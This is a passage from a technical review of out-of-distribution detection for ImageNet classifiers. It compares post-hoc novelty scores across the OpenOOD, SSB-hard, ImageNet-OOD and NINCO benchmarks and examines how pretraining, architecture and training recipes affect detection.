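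The kNN score measures how densely the training images fill a region of the feature space, so it can miss a new class that falls in a dense region. This probably happens more often with 1,000 known classes than with ten, since 1,000 classes cover more of the space. In OpenOOD's tests, kNN did very well with CIFAR-10 as the known classes but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-1K.

The score also takes a lot of memory and computation. Storing the features of 1.2 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes for a ResNet-50, and the system has to compare each new image with all of them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the stored features could reveal private training data.

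### Near and far results on three networks

Activation shaping (ASH) sets most of the numbers in an image's feature vector to zero and scales up the ones that remain. It then computes the energy score from the altered features, so it needs no training images.

Shin and Kim ran these scores on three networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROCs on OpenOOD's two near sets and three far sets:

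| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 86.3% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 62.4% | 79.0% | 73.2% | 81.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 92.7% | 75.2% | 91.5% |
| kNN | 68.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 89.2% |
| ViM | 72.0% | 92.6% | 77.0% | 92.9% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
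| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% | 46.5% | 44.6% |

On Swin-T, Mahalanobis distance, kNN and ViM beat MSP by 3 to 7 points on the far sets, but MSP had the highest AUROC of the six scores on the near sets.

The contrast is sharper on SSB-hard alone. The next table gives the difference from MSP in AUROC points, from the same tests:

| Score | ResNet-50, SSB-hard | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, SSB-hard | ViT-B/16, far |
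|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.0 | +4.2 | −10.1 | −7.1 |
| Mahalanobis | −23.6 | −11.1 | +2.6 | +6.6 |
| kNN | −12.6 | +5.1 | −3.1 | +4.7 |
| ViM | −6.6 | +7.4 | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| ASH | +0.8 | +10.5 | −15.0 | −34.5 |

Every gain over MSP on far-distribution images was smaller on SSB-hard, and several became losses. The best result on SSB-hard, from Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16, was only 2.6 points above MSP. On ResNet-50, the same score had an AUROC of 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

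Zhang and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability (MSP) with 18 other post-hoc methods on ResNet-50. Fourteen beat MSP on the far sets, but only six did on the near sets. ASH did best on the near sets, scoring 2.2 points above MSP. Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax, a much simpler change, added 1.1 points, half as much as ASH.

Their kNN result with ResNet-50 was 71.1% on the near sets, compared with Shin and Kim's 68.6%. The two tests may have used different values of $k$. MSP did better than both.

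ASH performed close to or below chance on the two transformers, even on far images. One explanation is that scaling up strong features only helps if known images have stronger features on average than novel ones, which may not be true of transformers. A transformer's features can also be negative, unlike a ResNet-50's, so keeping only the largest values probably discards useful information in the large negative ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect more generally that most post-hoc scores suit the convolutional networks they were designed for.

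Architecture can't be the whole explanation, though, because training can reverse the order of the two simplest scores, MSP and energy, on the same architecture. Energy beat MSP on OpenImage-O by 97.1% to 92.5% with the ViT-B/16 in the ViM tests, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but lost by 76.5% to 84.9% on the same set with the ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet-1K.

### Changing the class but not the style

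The far test sets often differ from ImageNet-1K in style as well as in class, so a score could do well on them by detecting an unusual style. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to minimise this possibility. Its 31,807 images, from 637 classes, all come from ImageNet-21K, so they went through the same collection process as the ImageNet-1K images.

ImageNet-OOD is also meant to contain only classes that are really new. It leaves out every known class, along with everything above or below it in WordNet. This excludes "frozen dessert", for example, which can include photographs of ice cream, a known class. It also leaves out all living things because WordNet's categories for them are unreliable. For example, WordNet doesn't place cattle under "herbivore", although the photographs of herbivores include cattle. Choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye then took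 20 hours. This step excluded the viola, which looks just like a violin unless the two are side by side. A final six-hour review removed individual images with doubtful labels.

ImageNet-OOD is a cleaner test than SSB-hard but a narrower one, because it excludes everything WordNet classifies as a living thing, including dinosaurs such as T-Rex. It is also easier, with a ResNet-50 using MSP reaching an AUROC of 79.2% on ImageNet-OOD and 72.1% on SSB-hard. The gap may arise because similar animals and plants are especially difficult, or because SSB-hard contains more images that actually belong to known classes.

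Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. These are the average AUROCs for seven of them:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| MaxLogit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| kNN | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B, a version of ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3, but neither beat MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where ASH-B was slightly worse. The best of the nine scores on ImageNet-OOD reached 80.7%, less than a point above MSP. It uses the cosine of the angle between an image's features and a class's weights.

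Yang and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier progress came from detecting changes of style. This comparison alone doesn't establish that, because the two sets also differ in how similar their classes are to the known ones. Each ImageNet-OOD class shares a direct parent with a known class in WordNet, as the coffee maker does with the microwave. The newer scores might have lost their advantage because the classes were more similar to the known ones, even if style had played no part.

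In a more direct test, they compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images of known classes in unusual styles, such as cartoons, origami and sculptures. They split each set into 100 groups by distance from the closest ImageNet-1K image and scored the images using a ResNet-50. At the same distance, energy, ViM and ReAct separated ordinary photographs of known classes from the ImageNet-R images better than from ImageNet-OOD's photographs of new classes. The difference wasn't statistically significant for MSP.

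On the 13 networks, a random ImageNet-R image scored higher than a random ImageNet-OOD image in 48.0% of pairs with MSP, 38.9% with energy and 35.9% with ViM. A detector of new classes should reach well above 50%, because the ImageNet-R images belong to known classes. All three methods fell short of that, though MSP came closest.

Yang and colleagues also tested the scores on ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so every AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROCs on ImageNet-OOD were close to that, but blurred images consistently scored as unfamiliar and noisy images as familiar. The scores can therefore depend on an image's appearance even when the network has learned nothing about classes.

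This matters for a system that will receive images of both new classes and new styles. At a threshold that rejects three quarters of the ImageNet-OOD images, MSP would also reject 18% of the ordinary photographs of known classes that the classifier labeled correctly, and 42% of the ImageNet-R images it labeled correctly. ViM would reject 22% and 69%, and kNN 58% and 83%.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

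Vaze and colleagues argue that a good classifier of the known classes is also a good detector of new ones. This seems intuitively plausible, since a network that has learned the fine differences between known classes may also detect when an image fits none of them. If they are right, improving the classifier might be better than looking for a new score.

Zhang and colleagues expected the two transformers to beat ResNet-50 for this reason, but they mostly didn't. ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.2% on the known classes, ViT-B/16 has 81.1% and Swin-T has 81.6%. With MSP, ResNet-50 had a near AUROC of 76.0%. Swin-T was slightly better at 76.8%, and ViT-B/16 was worse at 73.5%.

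The transformers do slightly better than ResNet-50 when each network is paired with its best score. Among the 18 existing scores Shin and Kim tested, the highest near AUROC was 78.2% on ResNet-50, 80.1% on ViT-B/16 and 79.7% on Swin-T. This supports the suspicion that some scores fail to use what transformers have learned. But the lead is less than 2 points, and it depends on choosing each network's best score after seeing the results.

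The claim is better supported when the architecture stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 and six others trained with different kinds of data augmentation. Their accuracies ranged from 74.7% to 77.6%, and their near-OOD AUROCs with MSP from 75.8% to 77.5%. The least accurate network had the lowest AUROC and the most accurate had the highest. The correlation across all seven was strong, at about 0.87, although seven networks is a small sample.

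Part of it may have little to do with new classes. AUROC compares novel images with all known images, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues calculated it separately for the two groups on ImageNet-OOD:

| Score | Correctly classified known images against novel ones | Misclassified known images against novel ones |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% |
| MaxLogit | 86.3% | 61.8% |
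| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% |

They don't name the network for this breakdown, but it is probably ResNet-50. With its accuracy of 76%, the MSP values combine to

$$0.76 \times 86.9\% + 0.24 \times 54.7\% \approx 79.2\%$$

which matches the AUROC that they report for a ResNet-50 with MSP. If the accuracy rose to 81% and both values in the MSP row stayed the same, the AUROC would rise to 80.8%. The network would be no better at telling a novel image from a correctly classified known one, but fewer known images would fall in the group that MSP handles badly.

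This effect adds about 0.3 AUROC points for each point of accuracy. Across the seven ResNet-50s, AUROC rose by about 0.5 points per point of accuracy, so the effect could explain a good part of the correlation if the near sets behave like ImageNet-OOD. It also makes the ViT-B/16 result more surprising, because that model's AUROC fell when 5 extra points of accuracy should have raised it slightly.

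The same breakdown explains MaxLogit's small lead over MSP on ImageNet-OOD. MaxLogit was slightly worse than MSP at separating novel images from correctly classified known ones, and its whole advantage came from giving higher scores to misclassified known images. This helps detect new classes but hurts failure detection, where the system should also reject misclassified known images. MSP beat all eight other scores in every failure-detection comparison that Yang and colleagues ran.

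Better training helped ASH more than it helped MSP. AugMix, an augmentation that mixes altered copies of each training image, raised the near AUROC on ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 77.5% with MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% with ASH, the best result in the benchmark. With ASH, retraining the network added 4.0 points, nearly twice the 2.2 points gained by replacing MSP with ASH on the original network.

Zhang and colleagues also compared an ordinary classifier with two models pretrained on much more data. All three used the same size of vision transformer. A linear probe on DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, was better than the classifier at both classification and detection. CLIP, which they did not train on the known classes, was clearly better on far images but not consistently better on near ones. Because of the difference in training data, these results are weak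 evidence about the effect of accuracy alone.

### The Vendi novelty score

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an image as novel if adding it to a known class would make that class more diverse. Their measure of diversity starts from the normalized feature vectors of the class's $N_c$ training images, which form the rows of a matrix $X_c$:

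$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N_c}X_c^\top X_c, \qquad V_c = \frac{1}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of $\rho_c$ add up to 1. If all the images have the same features, one eigenvalue is 1 and $V_c$ is 1. If they fall into two equal groups with features at right angles, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and $V_c$ is 2. $V_c$ is therefore something like the number of different kinds of image in the class.

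The novelty of a new image is the increase in $\log V_c$ when it joins the class. Pasarkar and Dieng approximate this using only the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_c$, and its direction, $u_c$. Multiplied by the number of images in the class, the increase is approximately

$$2 - \frac{2\,\big(u_c^\top \hat f(x)\big)^2}{\lambda_c}$$

The squared term is 1 if the image points exactly along the main direction of the class and 0 if the image is at right angles to that direction. With $\lambda_c = 0.8$, an image with a squared term of 0.9 has a novelty of −0.25, and one with a squared term of 0.4 has a novelty of 1.

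The full score adds up these novelties over the most probable classes, giving more weight to classes with higher softmax probabilities. It sometimes subtracts a similar term for the whole training set, much as relative Mahalanobis distance does. Removing the weighting lowered the average AUROC over all five near and far sets from 89.3% to 85.0% on ResNet-50, but only from 87.5% to 87.3% on ViT-B/16.

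The FPR95 results below come from Pasarkar and Dieng's test of their own method on SSB-hard. The test follows OpenOOD, so FPR95 here probably counts rejected known images instead of accepted novel ones. Random guessing still gives an FPR95 of 95%. GEN uses only the largest softmax probabilities, and AdaSCALE, a successor to ASH, chooses how much to scale each image's features.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | Average of ResNet-50 and Swin-T | Average of all three |
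|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.4% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| GEN | 82.2% | 77.4% | 79.0% |
| kNN | 89.0% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| ASH | 93.5% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| AdaSCALE | 85.9% | 71.7% | 76.4% |
| Vendi novelty score | 83.8% | 72.3% | 76.1% |

On Swin-T alone, MSP's FPR95 works out at 80.9% and ASH's at 95.7%, slightly worse than guessing.

The Vendi score had the lowest average by a small margin, though GEN did better on ViT-B/16. The Vendi score's lead in AUROC was clearer. Averaged over the three networks, it reached 75.2% on SSB-hard, compared with 70.9% for MSP and 72.6% for the next best score, a relative Mahalanobis distance with normalized features. Its gain of about 4 points over MSP is larger than most on this set, but only about half its gain on iNaturalist.

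Pasarkar and Dieng tuned most of the scores using images of random noise as the novel examples. This avoids using real novel images, but noise looks nothing like SSB-hard, so some of the competing scores may have been poorly tuned. On ViT-B/16, Shin and Kim got a slightly better FPR95 of 86.5% for kNN.

The Vendi score avoids the main practical drawback of kNN, since it stores only one direction and one eigenvalue per class. It worked just as well when Pasarkar and Dieng estimated these from 1% of the training images.

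### Adding a class-specific distance

Shin and Kim's add-on, the distance within 16 directions chosen for the predicted class, gives more consistent gains on SSB-hard. In their own tests, it raised the AUROC of all 18 existing scores on each of seven networks. The weight of the added distance was the same throughout, and they estimated everything else from known images. Some of the results on SSB-hard were:

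| Score | ResNet-50, AUROC | ResNet-50, FPR95 | ViT-B/16, AUROC | ViT-B/16, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.1% | 74.5% | 68.9% | 86.4% |
| MSP + add-on | 76.0% | 71.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| Energy | 72.1% | 76.5% | 58.8% | 92.2% |
| Energy + add-on | 78.0% | 71.7% | 69.8% | 88.7% |
| kNN | 59.5% | 86.2% | 65.8% | 86.5% |
| kNN + add-on | 68.9% | 81.3% | 71.6% | 84.6% |
| ASH | 72.9% | 73.7% | 53.9% | 93.5% |
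| ASH + add-on | 77.8% | 70.6% | 68.7% | 89.8% |

The add-on raised AUROC most for scores that had done badly, partly because they had more room to improve. MSP with the add-on still beat kNN with the add-on on both networks. But on textures, the add-on lowered the AUROC of half of the 18 scores on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, by up to 1.8 points.

FPR95 improved less than AUROC. On ResNet-50, ASH with the add-on beat plain MSP by 5.7 points of AUROC but only 3.9 points of FPR95. If FPR95 is defined here as it is in OpenOOD, a system using this combination would still have to reject about seven in ten known images to catch 95% of SSB-hard images.

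## NINCO: how much of the gain comes from pretraining

On SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, where most of the networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, few scores beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) by much. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K makes a bigger difference. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested ten network designs with and without this pretraining on NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from new classes. Pretraining lowered the average FPR95 from 67.0% to 53.9% with MSP, and from 52.8% to 33.8% with a version of Mahalanobis distance.

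These gains are harder to interpret than they look, because ImageNet-21K includes many classes that the tests treat as novel.

### Images without any known class

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") because most existing test sets contained objects from known classes. They inspected 400 random images from each set. Excluding unclear images, they found a known class in 20% of the images from ImageNet-O and 42% of those from SSB-hard. Sometimes the class names overlapped. For example, rainbow lorikeet was supposed to be a new class, but lorikeet is a known one. In other images, a known object was in the background.

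These mistakes penalize better networks. One photograph of a flying fox, a novel class, had oranges, a known class, in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges, so its high confidence counted as an error. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. A contaminated test set can therefore hide part of the benefit of a better network, including the benefit of pretraining.

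NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from a collection of species photographs, and the rest are mostly foods, objects and scenes from other datasets and websites. Only one class came from ImageNet-21K. Bitterwolf and colleagues excluded anything that might fit any name of a known class. For example, they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as novel, because it fits the name "orangutan", even though another name listed for that class refers only to the Bornean species. They then looked at every image themselves, with a classifier's five most likely known classes on screen as a reminder. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible or if they weren't sure.

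NINCO calculates FPR95 for each of its 64 classes and averages the results, so a class with few images counts as much as one with many. Many of the classes were chosen to be difficult, so the average doesn't estimate how often a detector would fail in ordinary use.

Results varied widely between classes. The best combination tested, Mahalanobis distance on a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, had an average FPR95 of 27.5%. But it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, a known class. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, apparently as bagels, although few people would confuse the two.

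### Which scores gain most

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested seven designs both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Four were transformers (ViT-B, SwinV2-B, and DeiT3-B at two image sizes) and three were convolutional networks (ConvNeXt-B, BiT and EfficientNetV2-M). Averaging over the seven gives these FPR95s:

| Score | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
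| MSP | 69.4% | 56.5% | 13 |
| MaxLogit | 71.1% | 49.4% | 22 |
| Energy | 79.5% | 50.3% | 29 |
| Mahalanobis | 67.0% | 52.4% | 15 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 60.1% | 46.7% | 13 |
| kNN | 73.7% | 59.1% | 15 |
| ViM | 67.3% | 48.9% | 18 |

Energy gained the most, partly because it had the most room to improve. On ConvNeXt-B, its FPR95 was 89.1% without pretraining, not far from the 95% expected from random guessing, and 43.3% with pretraining. Energy went from clearly worse than MSP to clearly better, the same reversal as between the two ViT-B/16 networks on OpenImage-O.

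Mahalanobis distance gained only slightly more from pretraining than MSP did on average, but its gains varied widely between models. Its FPR95 fell from 60.0% to 27.5% on ViT-B and from 83.5% to 50.0% on BiT, but hardly changed on SwinV2-B and EfficientNetV2-M. Relative Mahalanobis distance was more consistent and had the lowest average FPR95 of these scores both with and without pretraining.

Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps in two ways. It makes the classifier more accurate, which tends to improve MSP, and it produces feature vectors that work better for detection. BiT is an example of the second effect. With pretraining, its accuracy was only 82.3% and its FPR95 with MSP was 67.8%, worse than several networks without pretraining. But with ViM its FPR95 was 40.7%, while no network trained on ImageNet-1K alone got below 53.7% with any score.

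Accuracy doesn't explain all of the MSP gain either. Pretraining raised EfficientNetV2-M's accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.6%, yet its FPR95 with MSP fell from 65.3% to 50.7%.

### The same architecture with and without ImageNet-21K

The 2025 results add more pairs and a better version of Mahalanobis distance, which divides each feature vector by its length before computing the distance. These are the FPR95s on NINCO for all ten designs that Müller and Hein tested in both forms:

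| Network | Type | MSP, without | MSP, with | Normalized Mahalanobis, without | Normalized Mahalanobis, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 64.1% | 46.2% | 50.5% | 28.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-T | convolutional | 66.1% | 51.6% | 52.3% | 32.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | convolutional | 62.9% | 41.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | convolutional | 63.8% | 38.7% | 43.0% | 18.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 72.8% | 67.0% | 63.1% | 44.6% |
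| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 72.2% | 56.8% | 61.3% | 35.7% |
| SwinV2-B | transformer | 69.5% | 48.2% | 52.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-S | transformer | 64.3% | 68.7% | 53.5% | 50.8% |
| DeiT3-B | transformer | 66.7% | 61.0% | 57.2% | 38.8% |
| DeiT3-L | transformer | 67.8% | 59.7% | 50.4% | 33.9% |

Pretraining improved detection in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was DeiT3-S with MSP.

On average, pretraining alone lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points, and replacing MSP with normalized Mahalanobis distance without pretraining lowered it by 14.2. Doing both lowered it by 33.3, about 6 points more than the sum of the two separate gains. Pretraining therefore accounts for 13.1 points (39%) of the total if it is counted first, and 19.1 points (57%) if the change of score is counted first.

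The pairs don't perfectly isolate the effect of pretraining, because the two versions of a design may also differ in image size or training settings. The versions also differ in accuracy, most of all for the ViT-B/16, which scores 79.2% without pretraining and 84.5% with it.

Comparing different sizes of the same design helps to rule out accuracy as the main explanation. ConvNeXtV2-T, the smallest of its family here, had an accuracy of 85.1% with pretraining, compared with 86.1% for the larger ConvNeXtV2-L without it. The smaller network's FPR95 was still about 12 points lower with MSP and 10 points lower with normalized Mahalanobis distance.

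Attention doesn't seem to be necessary for good detection. With normalized Mahalanobis distance, the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-L, a convolutional network, had the lowest FPR95 of all 44 networks, at 18.4%. EVA02-L, a pretrained transformer that was 2 points more accurate, was close behind at 18.6%. The base sizes of the two were also close, at 22.4% and 23.8%. The earlier impression that transformers are better detectors may come largely from comparing pretrained transformers with older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50.

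Architecture still makes some difference. Among the base-size networks without pretraining, normalized Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 44.7% on ConvNeXtV2-B and 61.3% on ViT-B/16. But the training method can matter about as much. Across four versions of ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21K pretraining, the FPR95 ranged from 31.6% to 45.9%.

Pretraining doesn't guarantee good detection either. An MLP-Mixer with ImageNet-21K pretraining reached only 65.4% on NINCO, slightly worse than a ResNet-50 without it. In Fort and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, by contrast, MLP-Mixer almost matched a vision transformer.

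### Training recipes for vision transformers

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared several hundred ImageNet classifiers. A subset of vision transformers did best, but many other transformers did not stand out. They left out Mahalanobis distance and other scores that use the features directly. Their test images came from ImageNet-21K, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 38% of the images they checked.

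Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, tested 296 transformers on NINCO to find out why some do so much better than others. Of these, 222 came from a study by Steiner and colleagues, who had systematically varied the training settings. These included the learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the weights), weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero), dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and the strength of data augmentation.

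The table shows three pairs of ViT-B/16 networks with ImageNet-21K pretraining. The last column gives the average FPR95 on 17 sets of synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones, which any good detector should reject.

| Weight decay, pretraining | Augmentation | Dropout | Learning rate, fine-tuning | Accuracy | NINCO, MaxLogit | NINCO, Mahalanobis | Synthetic, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
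| 0.1 | none | yes | 0.01 | 82.5% | 47.7% | 33.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | light | no | 0.01 | 82.5% | 53.4% | 46.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | medium | no | 0.01 | 84.5% | 46.5% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | medium | no | 0.03 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 33.1% | 58.5% |
| 0.1 | strong | no | 0.01 | 83.9% | 48.8% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | strong | no | 0.03 | 83.6% | 47.2% | 30.9% | 38.9% |

The two networks with 82.5% accuracy differ by 13 points on NINCO with Mahalanobis distance. The two with 84.5% accuracy are almost equal on NINCO, but one rejects the synthetic images and the other accepts more than half of them. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one network over the other in either pair.

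The last two networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning learning rate. The higher rate made results 2.4 points worse on NINCO and ruined detection of the synthetic images.

Mahalanobis distance worked most reliably on networks pretrained with the larger weight decay and fine-tuned with the smaller learning rate. The 14 networks trained this way had an average FPR95 of at most 1% on the synthetic images and between 28.5% and 41.9% on NINCO. Within this group, networks that had been more accurate on ImageNet-21K tended to detect out-of-distribution images better.

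But the best recipe depends on the score. MaxLogit usually did better on NINCO with the larger learning rate and the smaller weight decay, and it reliably detected the synthetic images under almost all settings. Its best results on NINCO were still much worse than those of Mahalanobis distance.

Müller and Hein suggest that weight decay gives the features a helpful structure and that gentle fine-tuning preserves it. The pretrained networks give this some support. Before fine-tuning, one network with medium augmentation had an FPR95 of 41.9% on NINCO with the larger weight decay, compared with 58.9% for the same recipe with the smaller one. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, the gap was only about 4 points, so fine-tuning must have made up much of the difference.

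Fine-tuning can also undo most of the benefit of pretraining for a particular score. In the 2025 tests, two ViT-B/16 networks started from the same ImageNet-21K weights but were fine-tuned differently, reaching accuracies of 84.5% and 85.1%. With plain Mahalanobis distance, the less accurate network had an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO and the other had 69.8%. Normalizing the features narrowed the gap to 10 points, so the more accurate network's features still contained much of the information needed to detect the new classes.

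For networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, stronger augmentation improved both accuracy and detection. Among these networks, MaxLogit's detection performance had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. Vaze and colleagues' claim that better classifiers make better detectors therefore holds fairly well within one architecture, one training set and one logit score. It fails when the score uses features that depend on details of training that accuracy doesn't reflect.

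### When the novel classes were in the pretraining data

ImageNet-21K has a class called "fur seal", so when a network pretrained on it rejects a fur seal as outside its final list of classes, that class may not be new to the network.

Hendrycks and colleagues warned that this kind of pretraining makes ImageNet-O trivial. The same concern applies to SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD, whose photographs also come from ImageNet-21K.

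The pretrained ResNet-50 still did poorly on ImageNet-O. But this doesn't show that the overlap is harmless, because MSP might have failed to use what the network had learned.

NINCO avoids most of the problem with repeated photographs, because 63 of its 64 classes come from elsewhere, but it still has repeated classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore checked each NINCO class for overlap with the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21K, with the help of an ImageNet-21K classifier, and then looked at whether pretraining helped more on the overlapping classes than on the others.

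Bitterwolf and colleagues report no substantial difference between the overlapping classes and the rest in how much pretraining changed detection, which suggests that the overlap doesn't explain the gain. For example, if pretraining lowered FPR95 from 70% to 50% on the overlapping classes and from 60% to 40% on the rest, the overlapping classes would be harder, but pretraining would help equally with both groups.

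This is the most direct evidence against the objection, but it isn't conclusive. The comparison divides only 64 classes into two groups, so it could easily miss a moderate difference. Several networks without any pretraining also performed quite differently on the two groups, so the groups weren't equally difficult. A class that is missing from ImageNet-21K may have close relatives there, from which the network could learn many of the same distinctions. A cleaner experiment would pretrain the same network twice, once on all of ImageNet-21K and once without the classes in NINCO and their close relatives.

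A detector can fail to reject a class that its network learned in pretraining. A vision transformer that still predicted ImageNet-21K labels classified 92% of the Galápagos fur seals as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. Yet the best detector on NINCO, which used Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, accepted 98% of them. Either fine-tuning had removed the distinction, or Mahalanobis distance didn't detect it.

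Fine-tuning on the known classes also improved detection with Mahalanobis distance for every pretrained ViT-B/16 that Müller and Hein tested in 2024. If detection depended mainly on retaining what the model learned about the novel classes in pretraining, further training without those classes would more likely have made detection worse.

The DINO transformer in Fort and colleagues' CIFAR tests and the DINOv2 linear probe in Zhang and colleagues' tests were both pretrained without ImageNet-21K labels, and both did well. Labels for the novel classes therefore don't seem to be necessary for pretraining to help.

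They may still help a lot. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CLIP, which learns from images and captions, as the starting point for a classifier. Some of their networks went straight from CLIP to fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. Others trained on about 12,000 ImageNet classes in between. The FPR95s for ViT-B on NINCO were:

| Pretraining | Accuracy | MSP | Best of the scores tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |
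| CLIP | 86.2% | 64.9% | 53.7% |
| CLIP, then 12,000 ImageNet classes | 87.0% | 48.8% | 39.1% |
| ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |

CLIP alone raised accuracy by 5 points but improved detection little. Adding the 12,000 classes raised accuracy by less than a point and lowered FPR95 by about 15 points with both MSP and the best score. With a second version of CLIP, the drop in FPR95 was smaller, at 12 points with MSP and 9 with the best score.

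These results fit the objection, because the additional classes probably included many of those in NINCO. They also fit a more favorable explanation, that learning thousands of fine distinctions produces features that separate new classes from known ones, whether or not the new classes were among the additional ones. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

Training an EfficientNet-B7 on extra images without adding classes did little to improve its detection of new classes. The method, called noisy student, uses an existing classifier to label a huge collection of images with the known classes. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 86.8%, and FPR95 with MSP fell from 66.8% to 63.2%, but the best FPR95 with any score worsened from 53.7% to 55.7%.

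The disadvantage of caption-based pretraining may come partly from the choice of score. In Müller and Hein's 2025 tests, a large transformer pretrained with SigLIP, a method similar to CLIP, had an FPR95 of 50.3% with MSP but 27.4% with normalized Mahalanobis distance. The lower rate is better than that of most of the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, though the SigLIP network is also much larger than a ViT-B.

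CLIP without fine-tuning was not competitive on NINCO. Its larger version had an FPR95 of 67.1% when it compared each image with the names of the known classes, although Galil and colleagues had reported promising results with this approach.

These alternatives remove one source of information about the novel classes, the ImageNet-21K labels, but the network may still have seen those classes during pretraining. A large collection of captioned images is likely to include photographs of donuts with the word "donut" in the caption, and a large unlabelled collection probably contains many photographs of donuts.

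Whether this matters depends on what the detector is for. The operator of a wildlife camera that counts sea lions may want it to set aside everything that isn't on its list, whether or not the network learned about fur seals in pretraining. Tests of pretrained networks on NINCO measure how well a detector does this, and so do tests on SSB-hard, apart from its mislabeled images and the photographs that the network may have already trained on.

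A biologist who hopes a camera will flag an undescribed species needs to know whether the network can detect a class that was absent from all its training data. Results from networks trained only on ImageNet-1K are a better guide to this, and they are considerably worse. In the 2025 tests on NINCO, the lowest FPR95 was 42.1% for a network trained on ImageNet-1K alone and 18.4% with ImageNet-21K pretraining. The figure for a pretrained network facing a completely new class could lie anywhere between these, or outside them if the class is easier or harder than those in NINCO.

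## Forty-four ImageNet models: Mahalanobis distance with normalised features

Plain Mahalanobis distance can be much worse at detecting new classes with a more accurate classifier. On NINCO, Müller and Hein measured an FPR95 of 58.2% for a SwinV2-B transformer with 87.1% accuracy on the known classes, and 31.3% for a ViT-B/16 with 84.5% accuracy. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so neither accuracy nor pretraining explains the gap. Müller and Hein attribute it to the lengths of the feature vectors. Dividing each vector by its length lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 to the same 31.3%.

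### Why length matters

Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. In many dimensions, this predicts how long the feature vectors $f$ should be. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the main directions of $\Sigma$, and $\mu_i$ are the components of the mean along them, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f\rVert^2 = \sum_i \left(\lambda_i + \mu_i^2\right), \qquad \text{Var}\,\lVert f\rVert^2 = \sum_i \left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\lambda_i\mu_i^2\right)$$

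SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If each had mean zero and variance 1, the squared length of a feature vector would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so nearly all vectors would have lengths between 30 and 34.

Lengths vary more if a few directions hold most of the variance. Müller and Hein therefore drew random vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's features. The lengths of these vectors varied little within each class. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied much more, both within and between classes, and some were extreme.

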